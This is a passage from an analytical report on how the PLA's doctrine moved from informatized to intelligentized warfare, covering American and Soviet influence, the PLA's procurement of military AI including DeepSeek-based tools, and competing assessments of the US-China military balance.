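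In March 2003, Jiang publicly urged military delegates at the National People's Congress to press on with "military changes with Chinese characteristics", as China Daily's *Push forward military changes* (2003) reported. The Politburo decided that year to borrow from military developments abroad, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Seeks a New Leap Forward*. By the end of 2004, a defence white paper had made an "RMA with Chinese characteristics" official policy, with informatization at its core. Official policy now broadly matched the views of the writers whom Pillsbury had identified as a small group at the AMS and the weapons institutes.

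### The official line on intelligentized warfare

Xi gave "intelligentization" of the military official standing in October 2017, when he called for speeding it up in his report to the party congress. Officers had already been writing about the idea, but the official phrase spread quickly. In 2016 Xiao Tiefeng of the AMS and two colleagues had described the PLA as still combining mechanization, meaning the supply of modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, with informatization. In February 2018 Xiao listed intelligentization alongside these two as something a world-class military needs. The two articles address slightly different questions, but the second closely follows the new party language.

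The white paper of July 2019 was cautious, stating in its official English version that war was evolving towards informatized warfare and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Two weeks later, Lieutenant General He Lei wrote in PLA Daily that such wars were not far off. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, also discussed intelligent warfare and expanded the official slogan for operations. The slogan's 2014 version had combined information dominance, precision strikes on vital points and joint operations, and the textbook added fighting across several domains as an integrated whole.

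In October 2020 the Central Committee set a goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary, that included developing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. Xi told the 2022 party congress that the PLA should study the characteristics of "informatized and intelligentized warfare" and build unmanned forces faster. In October 2025 the Central Committee's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan repeated the call for unmanned and intelligent forces and added a call for the means to counter those of an enemy.

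Even so, intelligentized warfare may not yet have the same status as informatized warfare. A phrase modelled on the old guideline slogans appeared 13 times in PLA Daily in 2021, but no authoritative text confirmed that it had replaced "informatized local wars". A future guideline would be harder to read as the consensus of the high command, because by October 2025 Xi had removed three of the six generals who joined him on the CMC in 2022.

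### One attack under both concepts

The 2020 textbook describes a "strategic strike" early in a war. The PLA would attack enemy command systems, airfields, ports and bases in its main direction, currently the southeast coast facing Taiwan, while staying on the defensive elsewhere.

In an informatized war, satellites, aircraft and ships would find targets and send their positions to a joint command post. Staff officers would compare the reports, decide which targets mattered most, and divide them among missile, air, naval and electronic warfare units. Jamming would blind enemy radars as the missiles arrived. Sensors would then check the damage, and the officers would order another round of strikes. The network would give everyone the same information within minutes, but people would still have to sort it and decide what to do. In the first hours, there could be far more information than they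 could handle.

In intelligentized warfare, software would combine sensor reports, estimate which command posts and data links the rest of the enemy force depended on, and offer the commander several plans with their likely results. If an air defence battery moved, the software would revise the plan. The commander would spend less time assembling a picture of the battle and more time judging whether to trust the software's picture.

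The weapons would change too. In the informatized version of the strike, a missile relies on outside sources to find its target. A swarm of drones could search an area, share what it found and reassign targets after losing some of its drones. It could continue even if jamming cut its link to headquarters, which would disrupt a force that depends on a central network.

Finally, the PLA would attack the enemy's judgment, in what Chinese authors call the cognitive domain. Besides destroying command posts, it would try to make the surviving commanders decide badly. It could plant false tracks in their sensors, overwhelm them with contradictory reports and send fabricated messages to their troops. Armies have always tried to deceive one another, and the PLA already had a doctrine of psychological and media warfare. The new elements are the speed at which machines can produce convincing falsehoods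 and the targeting of the enemy's decision software.

Intelligentized warfare still depends on the sensors, data links and joint command of informatized warfare. General Chen Zhou of the AMS told The Economist in 2012 that the PLA was only partly mechanized and would not be fully informatized until well after 2020. He admitted that the PLA did not always know where to invest. The magazine pointed out that Western forces had mechanized first and informatized later, while China was attempting both at once. The PLA then took on intelligentization before it had finished informatizing.

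### Doubts about machines in command

In 2016 Chen Hanghui, an officer at the army's command college in Nanjing, predicted in an article on AI that battle would become too fast for the human brain and that commanders would have to hand most decisions to machines. Other Chinese military researchers have been more wary. Officers cannot easily check how a neural network arrived at its advice. The PLA also has little combat experience to train one on, because it last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. The PLA plans to attack its opponent's judgment, and an enemy could do the same to the PLA by feeding its system false data. Articles in PLA Daily have argued that machines should advise and carry out plans while people make the decisions.

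Software that recommends an attack for reasons nobody can explain also poses a political problem, because the PLA's command system is designed to keep every important decision under party control. Commanders share authority with political commissars and party committees, and Jiang reminded the CMC in 1997 that people, not weapons, were the decisive factor in war.

Beijing has made some of this caution official. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government said that humans should keep control of weapon systems, and in November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment settles how much autonomy the PLA would give a drone swarm over the Taiwan Strait.

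### Where the ideas came from

The PLA took a good deal from Soviet military thought. In 1995 Chinese authors were writing about a "third military-technical revolution", an idea from Soviet journals, which they did not cite. In both Soviet and Chinese military science, strategists are expected to forecast the next form of war, which helps explain why the CMC has repeatedly announced a new one. Marshall took an interest in the Soviet influence. In July 2003 the Dupuy Institute, a research organization in Virginia, completed a study for him called *Soviet/Russian Influence on Chinese Military Doctrine*, which Lawrence lists among the institute's contracts in *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment*.

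The Gulf War mattered more for the 1993 guideline. The group that drafted it finished in late 1992, about two months before Jiang's speech. Krepinevich completed his assessment of the RMA for Marshall only that year, so it is unlikely to have had much influence. PLA officers could see for themselves how Iraq's army had been defeated, and it had relied, like their own, on massed ground forces and Soviet-designed equipment.

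The influence of American theory is easier to detect a little later. The introduction to *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), a reprint of one of Marshall's memos, explains that Defense Secretary William Perry set up a group under Marshall in early 1994 to coordinate the Pentagon's work on the RMA. In 1995 PLA Daily began to publish articles on the subject almost every week, and Wang Pufeng began his by citing Marshall's opinion. When American researchers came to Beijing in March 1998 to discuss the RMA, their hosts asked practical questions about simulations, how a US division commander moved between command posts, and how the Pentagon protected its networks.

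The most famous evidence is a remark that Chen Zhou made to The Economist in 2012. "Our great hero was Andy Marshall in the Pentagon," he said. "We translated every word he wrote." Chen had been the main author of the four most recent defence white papers, so the remark connects Marshall's office to people who wrote official policy. But the PLA cannot have translated every word, because Marshall's reports rarely had more than a dozen readers, who were not allowed to make copies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It could translate only what had become public. The magazine also says Chen called Marshall's ideas highly influential in the PLA's modernization, which goes further than the exhaustive study he described to The Economist. As a general talking to a Western magazine, he may have overstated even the extent of that study out of politeness.

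The office was therefore partly reading its own ideas, at least in the Chinese RMA articles of the mid-1990s. The articles were still useful because they showed that a possible opponent took those ideas seriously, but it would have been a mistake to treat them as independent confirmation of the theory. Soviet officers had studied American weapons, Marshall had studied the Soviet officers, and Chinese authors had studied both, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than three separate judgments would have been. Marshall did also fund work that did not suit him. Lawrence recalls that a 2004 study for the office, on the value of knowing where the enemy is, did not provide overwhelming support for the RMA.

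Chinese officers' own contribution is clearest where they had to adapt the borrowed ideas to a weaker and poorer force. In April 1998 Wang Baocun argued in PLA Daily that China's civilian networks were developing faster than its military ones and could speed the PLA's progress. He added that information technology, unlike stealth or nuclear technology, was hard to keep secret and would spread through trade. The American political scientist Eliot Cohen had made some of the same points in 1996, but Wang turned them into a plan for catching up.

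Major General Dai Qingmin, a specialist in information warfare, made another adaptation in 2000. He used *sha shou jian*, the term Pillsbury had linked to a secret weapon, for a range of information weapons. He thought a single strike would fail because a superior enemy's network could survive it, so he wanted the PLA to strike the network repeatedly or from several directions at once, as well as improve its ordinary weapons. His view also counts against Arthur Waldron's prediction at Newport that a Chinese operation would stake everything on a single psychological blow.

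In a 2001 article in the journal of a Beijing institute with ties to Chinese intelligence, Zhou Fangyin discussed an "information umbrella" that might replace the nuclear one. Nuclear weapons deter because nobody dares to use them, but a state can use superior information every day in peacetime to watch an opponent and hide its own forces. American officers also valued information, but mostly as a way to win battles that had already begun.

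The party's authority over the army sets Chinese doctrine apart from its American sources more than any of these ideas does. Jiang told the CMC in 1997 that he was always thinking about whether the army could win a high-tech war and whether it would remain under the party's absolute leadership.

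## Forces, purchases and exercises: how far practice followed the writings

Some forecasts from the 1990s were specific enough to compare with how the PLA has since developed. Pillsbury's 2000 book listed the weapons and methods that Chinese RMA writers wanted. The working group at the Office of Net Assessment's 1996 Summer Study imagined China catching up with the United States by 2015. Wang Zhenxi, an adviser at a strategic studies institute in Beijing, expected the RMA to reach its "senior stage" around 2030.

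### The RMA writers' list

Most of the list looked far out of reach in 2000, given the age of the PLA's equipment. China has since acquired at least an early version of nearly everything on it.

| What the writers wanted | What China did | What has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Networked forces | Created the Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare in December 2015; broke it up in April 2024 | Use of the network in a war |
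| Antisatellite weapons | Destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in January 2007 | A known attack that destroyed another country's satellite |
| Computer attack | Gained access to American infrastructure networks, according to US agencies in 2024 | A known wartime attack on a military command system |
| Strikes on command systems | Paraded missiles able to reach Guam in 2015 | Use in combat |
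| Directed energy | Paraded a ship-mounted laser in September 2025 | Public proof of its performance or wide service |
| Preemption | Kept "active defence", which leaves room for an early strike | A first strike; the last major war was in 1979 |

The antisatellite test is the clearest case of practice following the writings, because China destroyed a satellite little more than a decade after articles on the subject appeared. Directed-energy weapons came much more slowly, although Chen Huan, writing in a defence-industry journal in March 1996, expected lasers, ultrasonic weapons and electromagnetic guns to arrive "in a continuous stream".

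Other forecasts are loose enough to fit almost any later development. Major General Sun Bailin of the AMS imagined "ant robots", powered by sound, that would hide in an enemy's equipment for decades and wreck it when war came. Nobody has built them, but in February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to disrupt them in a crisis. The purpose is the same, but the technology is so different that counting this as a success for Sun would be generous.

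The PLA's strengths do not match the writers' priorities on submarines. Captain Shen Zhongchang and colleagues at the Chinese navy's research institute predicted that the submarine would be the most powerful weapon in another world war. Yet *Peace Disease*, a study by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls submarine and antisubmarine warfare an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy. This weakness may reflect the difficulty of building quiet submarines and finding an enemy's more than any lack of interest.

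Even a close match between an article and a later weapon does not prove that the article guided the purchase. The officers who favoured Local War also wanted new equipment, and in the 1990s they complained about slow progress on aerial refuelling, early-warning aircraft, amphibious forces and an aircraft carrier. China has since acquired all of these, and its third carrier is larger than the first two and the first with a flat deck, as the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) notes. China's economy grew enough for it to buy much of what both groups wanted, so it did not have to make the choice that Pillsbury had expected, and the purchases cannot show which writers won the argument.

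A 2019 CNAS paper raises the possibility that China followed a deliberate strategy to offset American military technology, but notes that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims that way. China's weapons would fit such a strategy, but they would also fit a reaction to the Gulf War and to the American carriers sent to Taiwan's aid in 1996. Choosing between these explanations would require budget papers or minutes of the Central Military Commission, which are secret.

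### Catching up by 2015

The Summer Study's working group looked 15 to 20 years ahead. In one scenario recorded by St. Martin and Eustace, China built large numbers of accurate ballistic missiles and used them to force Taiwan into reunification. In another, it caught up with American military technology by 2015, acquiring antisatellite weapons, an air defence laser, stealthy ships and air defences that could find stealth aircraft. American bases, carriers, aircraft and satellites would then be vulnerable, and China could create a Pacific "keep out zone".

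China built the missiles, but Taiwan has not given in. China also had not caught up with the United States by 2015. That September, RAND's *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (2015) compared the two militaries in ten kinds of operation, in conflicts over Taiwan and the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, at four dates from 1996 to 2017. RAND judged that China was not close to the United States in total capability but did not need to be to challenge it near the Chinese coast. The United States is still ahead, but in December 2026 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, judged the gap to be the smallest since 2018 (Ng, 2026, *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia*).

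China has come much closer to achieving the keep-out zone. In Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?*, published in July 2026, the former CIA analyst John Culver writes that Chinese missiles can hit every American base, port and airfield from Okinawa to beyond Guam. Bruce Jones, a Brookings scholar, says China has the advantage in surface naval warfare and air defence inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. But both see a large American advantage under water, so "keep out" is too strong. American surface ships and aircraft could also still enter the zone in a war, though their losses might be unacceptable.

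The working group had described the zone as a result of China catching up with the United States. China mostly established the zone while still behind, because it could aim missiles from its own territory at a small number of distant American bases.

Aaron Friedberg, who presented the scenarios at Newport, insisted that they were possibilities rather than predictions. The group also imagined a unified Korea, the collapse of the US-Japan alliance and a nuclear-armed Japan, none of which has come about. Citing only the scenario that partly came true would exaggerate the group's foresight. Its 1996 list of vulnerable targets has held up better. It included American forces at fixed forward bases, and thirty years later Culver reports that almost none of the bases within Chinese range have hardened facilities, while many Chinese bases do.

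### Intelligent weapons by 2030

Wang Zhenxi predicted that by about 2030 the armed forces of all countries would have highly skilled people, integrated command networks, advanced training, intelligent weapons, scientific organization and creative doctrine. He expected a new phase to begin once troops widely used robots and other new weapons in combat. He was, if anything, too cautious about drones, since Russia and Ukraine already use them in enormous numbers, though the PLA has had no war in which to do so.

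China first displayed the GJ-11 stealth attack drone at its National Day parade in 2019, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. By the parade of September 2025, unmanned systems had become the main attraction. They included ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade can show that a vehicle exists and that the government wants foreigners to see it, but not whether the aircraft can keep up with a piloted jet in battle, under jamming.

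Exercises are somewhat better evidence. The Heritage Foundation concludes from the Joint Sword exercises around Taiwan that the PLA has many advanced aircraft able to operate against the island without refuelling. The exercises show the aircraft's range and numbers, but not how they would perform under fire. Missile tests reveal more because they show whether the missile reaches its target. In September 2024 China fired an unarmed intercontinental missile about 11,000 km into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. That December it launched several in quick succession, which suggested it was practising firing back on warning of an incoming attack. None of this tests the people, training and organization that Wang expected to mature along with the weapons.

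### What the PLA has tried to buy

The most detailed recent evidence on intelligentized warfare comes from the PLA's own procurement requests. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assembled more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests in a larger collection, translated them by machine, and then read many of the translations against the Chinese originals.

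The requests follow the doctrine closely. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes, including face swaps. Several units wanted software to recognize submarines by their sound, and others wanted to calculate satellite orbits, which would help them track and perhaps attack satellites.

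Most of the requests had small budgets, however, and deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems in the collection, which excludes classified requests. They counted virtual reality and data management as AI-related. They also warn that the Chinese word for "target" can simply mean an object to detect, and that some of the space "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital mechanics. The documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check its interpretation.

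Requests are also evidence of what the PLA lacks. Many are for submarine detection, which fits the weakness that CSIS describes. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA wants decision-support software partly because it sees weaknesses in its officer corps. Wang had expected skilled people and intelligent weapons to arrive together, whereas the PLA hopes that the weapons will compensate for weaknesses in its personnel.

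Contract awards are stronger evidence than requests because a supplier has at least agreed to do the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, only 338 of which won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA still led, although newer suppliers won 764 contracts. The requests and awards do not match item by item, but there is less than one published award for every three requests, so a request is not proof that a contract followed. According to CSET's *Military-Civil Fusion* page, an earlier CSET study examined nearly 350 AI equipment contracts from 2020. The number of contracts has probably grown greatly since then, but the studies selected contracts differently, so their counts cannot be used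 to calculate a growth rate.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a regular supplier, won 14 public contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects sensors to weapons at sea. Others involved tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones. An award notice does not record whether any of this work succeeded or reached a ship.

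Large language models spread quickly through the requests. In March 2025, about two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". That August another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information and analyse flight paths. McFaul and Bresnick, who both hold fellowships named after Andrew Marshall, give these examples in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026). They also found a research laboratory asking for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which need a US licence for export to China, to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models. They argue for tighter export controls, but concede that they cannot tell from the documents how many American chips the PLA uses. Many other requests required Chinese technology.

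Counts of these requests vary. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) refers to dozens of documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, said it had seen a dozen from 2025 and could not verify all those Jamestown cited. Patent applications are even weaker evidence, because an institute can file one without having the data or building the model. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, reported that a state-owned defence institute applied in December 2024 to patent a method for training a military language model on secret and open intelligence.

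### Command, training and the purges

The Pentagon's annual report on the PLA, published on 23 December 2025, judged that the PLA was still advancing towards its 2027 goals and a capability against Taiwan despite extensive purges (summarised in Erickson 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*). But according to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon also thought that Chinese services would struggle to coordinate missile and air strikes and assess the damage quickly enough. Such coordination is the core of informatized warfare.

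The Strategic Support Force was supposed to help connect the PLA. Xi abolished it in April 2024, little more than eight years after creating it, and replaced it with an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, which runs the networks. He may have decided that the combined force had failed, or that the networks were too important to leave under another headquarters, but public sources do not show which. Either way, the units responsible for connecting the PLA had to reorganize again.

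"Peace disease" is the PLA's own expression for the complacency of an army that has not fought for decades. Jones and colleagues interviewed military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India, Australia and the Philippines who had dealt with the PLA directly. They expect the PLA to have trouble with targets it has not planned for, such as a moving missile launcher. They also expect commanders and political commissars to disagree or respond slowly in combat, and warn that corruption may have produced defective weapons and falsified training certificates. They deliberately looked for weaknesses to balance studies that dwell on strengths, and their interviewees had seen the PLA only in peacetime or in minor clashes. Eric Heginbotham, one of the three, had also led RAND's 2015 scorecard, so the group was hardly inclined to dismiss the PLA.

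Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, argues that the PLA's main purpose is still to keep the party in power, not to prepare for war. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, argues the opposite. Culver reports that Xi has dismissed at least 53% of all three- and four-star officers since 2024. The official explanations that Tirk collects include corruption and damage to the PLA's ability to fight, but also threats to party control and to Xi's authority as CMC chairman. The purges are consistent with both views, since a leader who wanted an army ready for Taiwan and one who wanted an obedient army might have removed many of the same people. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the new officers can command.

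### Three readings of the same balance

The three contributors to the Brookings exchange agree on many facts but reach different conclusions. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at Brookings, writes that China is "not even close to parity". Bruce Jones thinks China could probably make American military action near its coast too damaging to sustain. Culver thinks the United States leads in several fields but that China's advantages are more relevant to a war over Taiwan.

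O'Hanlon and Culver disagree largely because they count different things. O'Hanlon's list of American strengths includes special operations, carrier operations, long-range logistics and armoured warfare on land, some of which would matter little in the Taiwan Strait. He also notes that the Chinese navy has more ships than the American navy but only half the tonnage. Culver looks at munitions and expects the United States to run out first. Marshall had raised the same problem of what to count when he wrote about the nuclear balance in 1982.

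They also disagree about the forces themselves. Bruce Jones believes the United States would probably prevail in space, while Culver considers the two countries increasingly comparable there. O'Hanlon sees a huge American nuclear advantage, but Culver thinks the two have become more comparable in nuclear deterrence as well, and expects China to increase its arsenal fivefold by 2035.

They also disagree about what recent American operations against Iran show. O'Hanlon thinks the bombing showed skill in running complex air campaigns, which the PLA has never had to develop, and that American missile defence crews gained valuable practice. Bruce Jones doubts that the United States could repeat such a campaign against Chinese air defences. Culver accepts that the missile defences performed well, but doubts that they could cope with the number of missiles China would fire, many of them at the defences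 themselves. O'Hanlon concedes that the United States has no experience of fighting an equal either.
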